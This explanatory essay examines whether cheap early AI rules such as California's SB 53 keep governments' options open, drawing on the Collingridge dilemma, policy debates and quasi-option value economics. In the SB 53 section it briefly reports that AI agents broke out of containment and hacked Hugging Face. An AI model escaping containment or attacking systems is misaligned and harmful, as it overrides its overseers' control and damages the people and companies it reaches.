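# Early rules as a way to keep options open in AI governance, and how such rules have fared in the past

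## What is an early rule, and what does it mean for one to keep options open?

An early rule is a law, technical convention or voluntary commitment that people adopt before they understand a technology's risks well. A recent example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the law's heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies that develop frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and have more than $500 million in revenue.

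These companies must publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe outside evaluators' role in it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must send a separate summary of the risks from using models inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents.

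California's SB 53 sets no score that a model has to reach and leaves the choice of tests largely to the companies. In 2025 nobody could have known which test results, from which companies, would turn out to matter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too soon may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. If a disclosure law works, it eases the dilemma by producing evidence for the next law. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI transparency laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

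Some people in AI policy want many more cheap rules of this sort to make it possible to respond later to risks nobody can yet describe. Others would rather wait, because a rule that legislators write in ignorance may be bad and hard to get rid of. Both sides can claim to be protecting the freedom to choose later.

### Option value

Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to choose later, with more information. Suppose someone is invited to a June wedding in another city and won't know until May whether work will get in the way. A hotel offers a room for $100 with no refund, or the same room for $115 with free cancellation until a week before. The extra $15 lets the guest wait until May to decide, and the option value is whatever being able to wait is worth to the guest.

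The $15 can be a bad buy, though. A guest who is certain to go gains nothing from it. Neither does one whose boss announces the schedule after the cancellation deadline, or one who hears in time but forgets to cancel. And if the room cost only $16, losing that money would hardly matter. The option is valuable only where there is some irreversibility, meaning that a decision or harm can't be undone, or can be undone only with great difficulty or expense.

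SB 53's reporting duties work like paying extra for a hotel room that can be cancelled. Companies spend staff time writing reports, the state spends money reading them, and a later legislature may know better what to regulate. The cost is low partly because legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A company with $500 million in revenue could decide that ignoring the rule costs less than following it, in which case the state may not get the information it paid for.

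With a new technology, it is less obvious than in the hotel example which choice keeps options open, because passing a law and passing none can both close something off. A legislature that waits can still write a better law next year, but in the meantime a developer may publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can recall them. A legislature that acts may have trouble repealing its law. Economists have a formula for weighing such losses against each other, but the definition of option value does not favor an early rule over waiting.

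### The Collingridge dilemma, the pacing problem and lock-in

Much of the case for acting early goes back to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

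*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or lead in gasoline. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car takes decades.

The pacing problem, the observation that law moves more slowly than technology, is easily confused with Collingridge's dilemma. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point out that decades separated the breakthroughs behind earlier technologies from their widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance over months. But faster lawmaking alone would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma. In 1908, even a legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would have had no reason to worry about smog.

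Lock-in occurs when a technology or a rule stays in place, whatever its merits, because it has become too difficult or expensive to change. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most latitude when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". Collingridge called much the same thing entrenchment and attributed it to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

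One of his cases, which Genus and Stirling retell, is energy planning. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks right and the planners build again. Meanwhile, efficiency and smaller local plants still seem riskier. Something similar can happen with rules. Firms hire people to comply with them, lawyers build practices around them, and a company that has adapted to a rule may prefer it to an unknown replacement.

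Collingridge thought that predicting a technology's effects was hopeless, so he argued that people should make decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and cost little to fix. He treated this as equivalent to keeping future options open, and he warned that flexibility is "generally similarly expensive". That warning is a problem for anyone who cites him in favor of cheap early rules. However, he was mostly thinking about the choice of technologies, such as many small power plants instead of a few big ones, and a reporting duty costs far less than a different electricity grid.

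Croy doubts that the advice helps anyone in practice. A person in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either, so they could not have known which kind of car would be cheapest to correct. He also rejects the idea that some decisions leave more options than others, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the total is always practically infinite. People want more of the *useful* options, and they need some ability to predict to pick those out in advance.

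SB 53 partly supports his view. A duty to report incidents needs a threshold, and lawmakers setting one have to guess which incidents will matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

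Croy thinks that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and casts doubt on each given how science and industry now work.

The historical record also makes the dilemma look less severe than it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists already understand exhaust. Regulators usually start late, for example after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then largely catch up. Parson adds that this depends on the environment not collapsing suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

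Parson is less reassuring about AI, which he lists among the weakly defined technologies. The term covers many different activities, so lawmakers may regulate the wrong ones or draw a boundary that researchers can get around, as happened with legislative attempts to ban cloning. He argues that if governments must act in such cases before they know much, they need to be able to loosen their controls as well as tighten them.

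### Six kinds of early rule

Early rules differ a good deal in what they ask of people, and it helps to separate six kinds.

- Duties to disclose information. SB 53 obliges developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.
- Building public expertise. A recent California law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release.
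- Reserve powers that take effect on a trigger. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, suggests that legislators could pass extra unemployment benefits now that start only if job losses mount.
- Technical defaults, where a default is what happens when nobody makes a deliberate choice. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama models on its users' data unless they opted out, and it offered the opt-out only in the European Union, Leach notes.
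- Prohibitions. The European Union's AI Act makes it illegal to use AI to generate subliminal messages.
- Promises not to regulate. SB 53 bars California's local governments from passing their own rules on frontier models.

The last of these closes options, even though it may look like the absence of a rule. SB 53, for example, will be an obstacle for a city council that wants to act on frontier models in 2030. Prohibitions are harder to classify, because a ban closes an option by definition, but a ban on something irreversible may keep many others open. Croy's problem is especially acute for reserve powers, since somebody has to choose the trigger years ahead. Disclosure duties and public expertise close off the fewest options, but they also prevent no harm until somebody acts on what they reveal.

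One law can contain several kinds of rule. Besides its reporting duties and its bar on local rules, SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A single verdict on whether the whole law keeps options open is therefore likely to mislead.

The same forms appear outside legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made if-then commitments, pledges to put a specific safeguard in place if a model shows a specific capability. These are triggers that no state enforces. Skladany considers them insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let the companies judge what is enough. An early rule that people follow without legal compulsion is a norm.

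### Three questions to ask of an early rule

Whether an early rule kept options open is a question about its history. It can be divided into three smaller questions, which apply equally to internet protocols, radio regulations and AI laws.

One question about an early rule is whether it lasted, because a rule that lapses after two years is no help in the tenth. It is too early to tell for SB 53, which is little more than a year old.

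Whether a rule keeps options open depends partly on who could amend it, how long that took and what it cost. Its age matters little if it lasted only because of lock-in. Some laws make change easier with a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless legislators renew them. SB 53 more modestly requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish any updates, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

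Later decision-makers exercise an option when they use the room for action that the early rule left them. The guest who forgot to cancel paid $15 for nothing, and a government that collects reports nobody reads also gets nothing for its effort. Whether anyone exercised the option is the hardest question to settle, because later action may have causes unrelated to the rule.

California already shows the difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later the Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations, which include mandatory standards,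 independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these is law yet. SB 53 may have contributed to the recommendations, since the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the law, advised on them. But they were also prompted, at least partly, by alarm over the Hugging Face hack, which the state had placed outside the law's reporting duty.

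## Who argues for cheap AI rules now, and who argues for waiting?

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, makes the most developed case for cheap AI rules. They want governments to hold off on heavy regulation while building the staff, information and legal powers to regulate competently later. In February 2025, Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the idea of option value to defend not passing AI bills. Other critics think the time for preparing is over.

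### Four premises

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They do not defend this premise because others have debated it at length. In a shorter piece for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) uses a 15-year horizon and thinks that even a small chance is enough for the argument.

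They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them. Governments have guessed badly before. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Forecasts can also be too low. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that solar power would level off or shrink, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

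Their next premise is that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. They offer libertarians the example of nuclear energy, where someone can believe that the United States overregulated power plants and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. If oversight is coming anyway, the remaining choice is whether the regulator will be prepared.

Last, they hold that preparation takes years, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late for a measured response, and may regulate harshly or incompetently instead. People who would rather wait can accept most of the other premises but have to reject this one.

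An earlier web draft of Winter and Bullock's essay had three premises and a 15-year horizon. One premise was that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The published version has four premises and leaves this one out, although Winter and Bullock also list it among five on a preview page of the website. Without it, pessimists can accept the argument too. But when Winter and Bullock reject stricter regulation, they still rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm.

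The wording on spending also differs. In the PDF dated April 20, Winter and Bullock say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital, and should be "not at all concerned" with the financial cost of realistic measures that seem likely to help. The published website uses "extraordinary" and "not much concerned" instead, as quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026).

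They argue that spending so much is worthwhile even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its money, because a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. This reasoning works only if the measures they recommend can do nothing worse than waste money. A 5% chance of helping is much less attractive if it comes with a 10% chance of doing harm, and they themselves tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures.

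### The measures, and why the authors call the burden negligible

Most of the measures are ways for governments to get information. Transparency requirements make companies publish information so that academics and rival firms can check it. Reporting requirements make companies send information to an agency, which can include trade secrets they could not safely publish. Winter and Bullock would put reporting at the federal level because most state governments can't handle such material securely. Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them.

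They also want a federal law to protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose work involves catastrophic risk. They want agencies and allied governments to share what they learn, and governments to pay for more testing of models.

They think hiring matters most. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they think even Britain spends far too little. One of their ideas is a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

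A few of the proposed measures concern how governments write rules. An agency would define "frontier model" and update the definition, since a compute threshold in a statute goes out of date. The federal government would publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights and could require its contractors to meet them. Congress would not bar state AI laws before settling on a federal approach.

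The authors say all this would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. The authors estimate that about five companies would each have had to send only one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea in public comments, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

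The email comparison leaves out the work of running the tests and writing up the results. That work would be minor for a large company that already tests its models, but noticeable for a newer one. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that whistleblower laws could bring frivolous lawsuits or help employees leave with trade secrets.

### The case for waiting

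In finance, a real option is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators have something similar, because they can act now or wait until they know more. A new rule therefore has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. A rule whose benefits exceed its costs can still be a mistake this year if lawmakers could write a much better one next year.

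Rinehart also argues that governments can act on AI without an AI statute. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and discrimination cases. He admits that waiting leaves companies unsure what the law will be, and thinks this is why some of them ask for legislation. But he would rather leave them unsure than have states pass bad laws to reassure them.

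A government's option to wait is only partly like a company's. A company that delays building a factory can usually still build it later, but a government that delays regulating keeps its option only if it will be able to act in time and nothing irreversible happens first. Winter and Bullock doubt that governments will be able to act in time, and they give a case where existing law might not have been enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock say that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm.

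Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. Detecting a dangerous model requires people who can test it and companies that tell them about it. That is most of what Winter and Bullock ask for, so on this point Rinehart is closer to them than his title suggests.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a broader case for leaving developers alone. He supports "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when people can build new things without prior approval. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) writes that this approach treats AI as innocent until proven guilty, while the strict precautionary principle does the reverse. Rinehart's argument depends on what lawmakers may learn by waiting, while Thierer argues for a default that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule.

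Thierer (2025) went further in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* and asked Congress for a pause on AI regulation. Such a pause would itself be an early rule, a promise not to regulate. Winter and Bullock reply that permissionless innovation tacitly assumes AI will not become very powerful. They have much less to say against permissionless innovation for AI that remains ordinary software.

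In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that statutes are prone to lock-in. They would rely instead on the common law, in which judges apply general standards such as reasonable care to each new case. For example, if a company keeps publishing a chatbot's false and damaging statements about someone, courts can extend defamation law to cover it. Lawsuits also bring out facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted.

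If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier suggest three precautions: a sunset clause, a "sunrise clause" that delays the law's start until, say, the agency has the expertise to enforce it, and a required review of whether the law has reduced the harm it targeted. They doubt that legislators will do any of this, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, and damages help only if the defendant can pay them. That works well enough for defamation and most traffic accidents, but much less well for a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice. Dickinson and Frazier allow for narrow, temporary statutes where a risk is truly new and affects whole systems. Bullock counts liability among the tools that keep options open, so the two sides disagree less about courts than about statutes.

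### Laws that take effect on a trigger

Another group of proposals would have legislators decide now but let the law take effect later. Skladany, who suggested unemployment benefits that start if job losses mount, would also use sliding scales. The more research showed AI was harming children's education, the less access they would have to it, but public funding would grow if research showed that AI was helping.

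He expects such laws to let governments deal with problems before they become unmanageable, make legislators think through several possible futures, and give developers advance notice of which rules are coming. He adds that legislators could always amend the laws, but Dickinson and Frazier doubt this.

Some AI companies have made if-then commitments, which work in a similar way. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks that AI models did not yet pose, without slowing development unnecessarily.

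The most detailed recent version comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" AI research done by AI systems. IFP proposes that experts specify which kinds of this automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading the benefits of its existing models.

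IFP points out that concrete thresholds might help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who expects AI research never to speed up enough to cross a threshold gives up very little by agreeing to a rule that applies only beyond it. But the threshold is as hard to choose in advance as any other trigger, and somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. IFP's 23 proposals are therefore mostly preparatory, and they include at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

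A sunrise clause and a trigger can also conflict. Under a sunrise clause, a law takes effect when the government is ready, while under Skladany's triggers it takes effect when the technology meets a set condition. If the technology meets that condition before the government is ready, the government will have a duty it can't yet carry out.

### Objections to building capacity

One worry is that an agency with new staff and powers will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this worry legitimate, but reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the measures they propose mostly help governments learn things and do not lend themselves to abuse. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can tend to turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters intended. A duty to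 report test results, for instance, could grow into a demand for far more.

Flexible rules also move decisions away from elected legislatures. An agency that skips public comment can update a rule quickly, but the public loses its chance to object. The Supreme Court has limited how much rulemaking Congress may hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to strike a balance.

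They add that unprepared governments may rush into something much less democratic. Their example is a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will ban private work on transformative AI and build it in a state-run "Manhattan Project". Yet they also say such a project would go better if the government had prepared for it. Preparation might give a government alternatives to such a project, as they hope, but it could also make the project easier to carry out.

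A more serious version of the worry is that a government will use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock are "basically convinced" that this risk is serious, so they don't propose any large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

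The drawback of this restraint is that hardly anything they recommend, apart from the conditional rules they mention, would let a government stop a dangerous project. A legislature would first have to pass another law.

Some people think private governance could work. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Clark, have proposed that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies under government supervision. Winter and Bullock like the idea but note that each version needs a competent public office to license or supervise the private regulators. If companies instead agreed on safety standards among themselves, they would have no power to enforce them on a company that refused.

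### Does preparing replace acting?

Critics who want stricter rules fear that governments will collect reports and hire experts instead of restricting dangerous AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, may be the best placed of these critics because he used to favor the cautious approach. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and that a law might have missed them while creating pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 and similar transparency laws in other states.

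Amodei now says that measures to keep options open "are not enough". He wants qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He bases this proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft.

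Amodei's change of mind partly supports the argument for cheap rules. He supported light rules when he knew less, and he now wants binding ones because he has learned more. But the evidence he puts first is his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, and he does not say that he learned about it from a report filed under a transparency law, so he might have reached the same view if SB 53 had never passed.

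Winter and Bullock had answered advocates of stricter rules in April. They argued that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. They also called sweeping measures such as a treaty ban politically unrealistic, and advised people who want them to support the cheap measures in the meantime.

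That advice assumes that passing a modest law does not make a stricter one less likely. The authors offer no evidence for this. A legislator who has already voted for an AI safety law may well feel that the job is done. In California, though, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and still sought stricter rules a year later.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is whether the rules are cheap. Dickinson and Frazier compare disclosure duties with the environmental impact statements that US law requires for some projects, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each. Even $2 million is less than half a percent of the revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. Their better point is that reports are useless when nobody in government can evaluate them. Winter and Bullock would agree, which is why they care so much about hiring.

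Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed regulation often helps innovation and that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. If he is right, governments could require much more than reporting without slowing innovation much. As he notes, though, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and AI companies may respond differently.

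The two sides also disagree about the risk of adopting a rule that is hard to undo. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of a California flammability standard for furniture fabric, which became a national standard in practice and spread potentially toxic flame retardants into homes across the country. Winter and Bullock also think that regulation is hard to undo, and use this as an argument against detailed rules. They are less worried about a reporting duty, because keeping one permanently would do little harm.

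A sunset clause, though an obvious compromise, suits this kind of rule badly because nobody knows when the government will need the reports. A five-year law may expire just before the reports become useful.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over whether anyone will make the later decision. Winter and Bullock argue against barring state AI laws because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would be unlikely to reverse the bar. But Congress would also have to pass the stricter law they want to prepare for. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. IFP expects that, without preparation, public alarm could lead to a crude response, such as a ban on new data centers.

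A reader who commented on Bullock's piece liked its distinction between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, and thought the decision would be harder. Amodei thinks it is time to use that capacity. Bullock, writing a month later, still advised governments to avoid overregulating in the short term. He and Winter would move to stricter rules once the need for them is clear, but they do not say what evidence would establish that need, and Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when that point has come.

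## When is acting early worth more than waiting?

The economic theory behind this dispute began with work on preserving wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government that must decide whether to allow irreversible development before it knows what the land is worth in its natural state. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. They showed that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis will approve such projects too readily, because the analysis leaves out the value of what the government would learn by waiting, which economists call quasi-option value.

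### A forest and two decisions

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland now or decide in ten years, and the forest will never grow back once cleared. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars at today's value. The farmland would be worth 60 over the first ten years and 120 after that. The forest would be worth 20 over the first ten years and, after that, 240 if one of its plants yields a good drug or 20 if none does. The two outcomes are equally likely, and botanists will know which is true by the time of the later decision.

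Clearing the forest now gives 180. Keeping it for good gives 20 plus an average of 130, or 150. A government that compares only those two totals, as in a conventional analysis, clears the forest. But it can also keep the forest for ten years and then choose. If there is a drug, it keeps the forest and gets 240. If there isn't, it clears the land and gets 120. Those outcomes average 180, and the 20 from the first ten years brings the total to 200, which is 20 more than clearing now.

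Write F for the forest's later value, A for the farmland's, and E for the average over possible outcomes. The quasi-option value is then

E[max(F, A)] − max(E[F], E[A]).

The gain from choosing after the news arrives is 50 here, the average result of doing so (180) minus the best average result of choosing before it (130). Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this gain can never be negative. Intuitively, a government that gets news can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

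The argument for waiting holds only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the government will learn more later. If the botanists will never find out, waiting is worth only 150 and the government should clear the forest. If a cleared forest could grow back at once for free, the government should also clear it now, collect the 60, and restore the forest if the drug appears.

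Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a closely related idea from investment theory in a 1994 book. Their option value is the best result when waiting is allowed, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. In the forest example that is 200 minus 180, or 20. Fisher argued that the two option values were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they coincide only in special cases. The 50 is what the news is worth to a government that has already decided to hold off, and the 20 is what the government gains from being able to hold off at all. The difference of 30 is what clearing now earns over keeping the forest for good.

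Quasi-option value alone does not justify waiting, though people easily assume it does. Suppose the farmland were worth 100 in the first ten years instead of 60. The botanists' news would still be worth 50 to a government that waited, but clearing now would give 220 and waiting only 200. Traeger's rule is to postpone only if the quasi-option value, plus any gain from simply doing the project later, exceeds the net benefit of going ahead now. So a critic who says that lawmakers will understand AI much better next year has shown that waiting has some quasi-option value, but that value may still be smaller than what is lost by waiting that year.

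Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica that found uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, however, giving up the chance to learn for another year reduced what people would pay by more than three quarters.

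### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In the forest example only clearing is irreversible, but with regulation both acting and waiting can be. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a pollution rule makes companies spend money they can never recover, for instance on scrubbers, which is a reason to wait. But pollution can also do permanent damage, so there is a reason to hurry too. Rinehart starts from the cost of a bad rule, and Winter and Bullock start from the harm a government could not prevent if it acted late, so both sides can cite the theory correctly.

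Whether the unrecoverable cost of acting outweighs the lasting damage from waiting depends on the numbers. In Pindyck's illustration, ending a source of pollution costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. By conventional analysis, acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and acting only if the damage is high is worth about $87 million more. If the pollutant clears half as fast, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

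Pindyck then allows the government to repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. If 90% is recoverable, acting now is better by $98 million, even with the faster-clearing pollutant. Below about 75%, waiting is better. This is the strongest support in the theory for cheap, reversible early rules, but the condition is demanding. In this example, a rule that lets society recover half its cost on repeal would not be reversible enough.

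In this model, a wider range of possible damage strengthens the case for waiting. If the damage will be either nothing or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case is worse. If the damage turns out to be high, a government that waited can adopt the policy then. If there turns out to be no damage, a government that acted early has wasted more money than it would have at $10 a ton. This reasoning depends on the government still being able to act effectively after ten years, which Winter and Bullock doubt.

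Climate researchers have applied these ideas for decades without agreeing on how quickly to act. Pindyck reviewed the studies in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) and found that those that left out catastrophes mostly favored moving slowly. Studies that included catastrophes favored stricter policy, but they had more or less assumed the catastrophe. Pommeret and Prieur challenged the earlier preference for going slowly in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (2009). In their model, society can pollute more today if a future policy would be cheap to adopt, but should pollute less if it would be expensive. Similarly, a government may need to restrict AI less now if it can step in cheaply later.

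The general pattern in climate policy, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), is that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early gains value when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon.

### A worked example for a cheap rule

A reporting duty differs from a scrubber, because it prevents no harm until somebody uses the reports. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that not every series of decisions contains a real option. There has to be a credible right to act, a limited downside, and a later decision that somebody actually makes. A simple formula can take account of all three:

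V = pqD − c − (1 − p)sK

- V is how much better the early rule is than doing nothing for now.
- p is the chance that the risk turns out to be severe.
- q is the chance that, if it does, officials exercise the option that the rule gave them.
- D is the extra loss they avoid by having the rule.
- c is the upfront cost.
- s is the chance that the rule stays in force if the risk turns out to be minor.
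- K is the cost if it does.

A law that makes developers report dangerous incidents might have a p of 0.1, a D of $600 million, a c of $20 million, an s of 0.8 and a K of $30 million. These figures are also invented. If officials are certain to act on the reports, the expected benefit is $60 million, the upfront cost is $20 million and the expected cost of an unneeded law is $21.6 million, so V is $18.4 million. If the chance that they act is only 50%, the expected benefit falls to $30 million and V is −$11.6 million. The law breaks even when q, the chance that officials act, is about 0.69.

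The table gives the break-even value of q after various changes to the example, with everything else held the same.

| Change | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| An unneeded law always ends (s = 0) | 0.33 |
| Upfront cost halves to 10 | 0.53 |
| Upfront cost doubles to 40 | Never breaks even |
| Avoidable loss is ten times larger | 0.07 |
| Avoidable loss and cost of an unneeded law are both ten times larger | 0.39 |

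In this example, raising q by ten percentage points is worth $6 million, while lowering s by ten points is worth $2.7 million. A legislature with a little money to spare should therefore spend it on people who can read the reports before spending on easier repeal. Doubling the law's cost, c, would make it not worth passing even if officials were certain to act.

A sunset clause would bring s down to zero, but it may also end the law too early. If this happens in half of the cases where the risk is severe, the law with the sunset clause is worth passing only if q is above 0.67, and is better than a permanent law only if q is below 0.72. A law that ended only once evidence had shown the risk to be minor would do better than one with a fixed end date, provided legislators could agree on what counts as evidence.

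The last two rows partly explain why the two camps fail to address each other's arguments. People who expect AI to transform society think D is enormous, and with a large enough D almost any cheap rule is worth having, even under a government that will probably ignore it. But if AI is that important, a bad rule that outlives its purpose could also be very expensive. Someone who raises D but leaves K at $30 million assumes that the rule will stay small.

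The formula treats q and s as unrelated, which overstates the early rule's value. A legislature too gridlocked to repeal an unneeded law is probably also too gridlocked to act on an alarming report. But the formula also omits a benefit of the rule, since reports showing that a feared risk is minor could prevent a much heavier law.

### What recent models of AI regulation prove

Most economic models of AI regulation study how fast society should let the technology spread while it learns about the dangers, and controlling that pace is a stronger intervention than a reporting duty. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks of misuse over time while companies in many sectors decide whether to adopt. The best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion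 to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt inefficiently, and regulation that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough to correct this.

In that model, knowledge grows whatever anyone does, so waiting is worthwhile. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn about the harms only if they adopt the technology. Waiting then teaches them nothing, so it has no quasi-option value. AI probably fits neither assumption perfectly. Researchers can find some flaws by studying an AI model in a laboratory, but they may discover others only after millions of people have used it.

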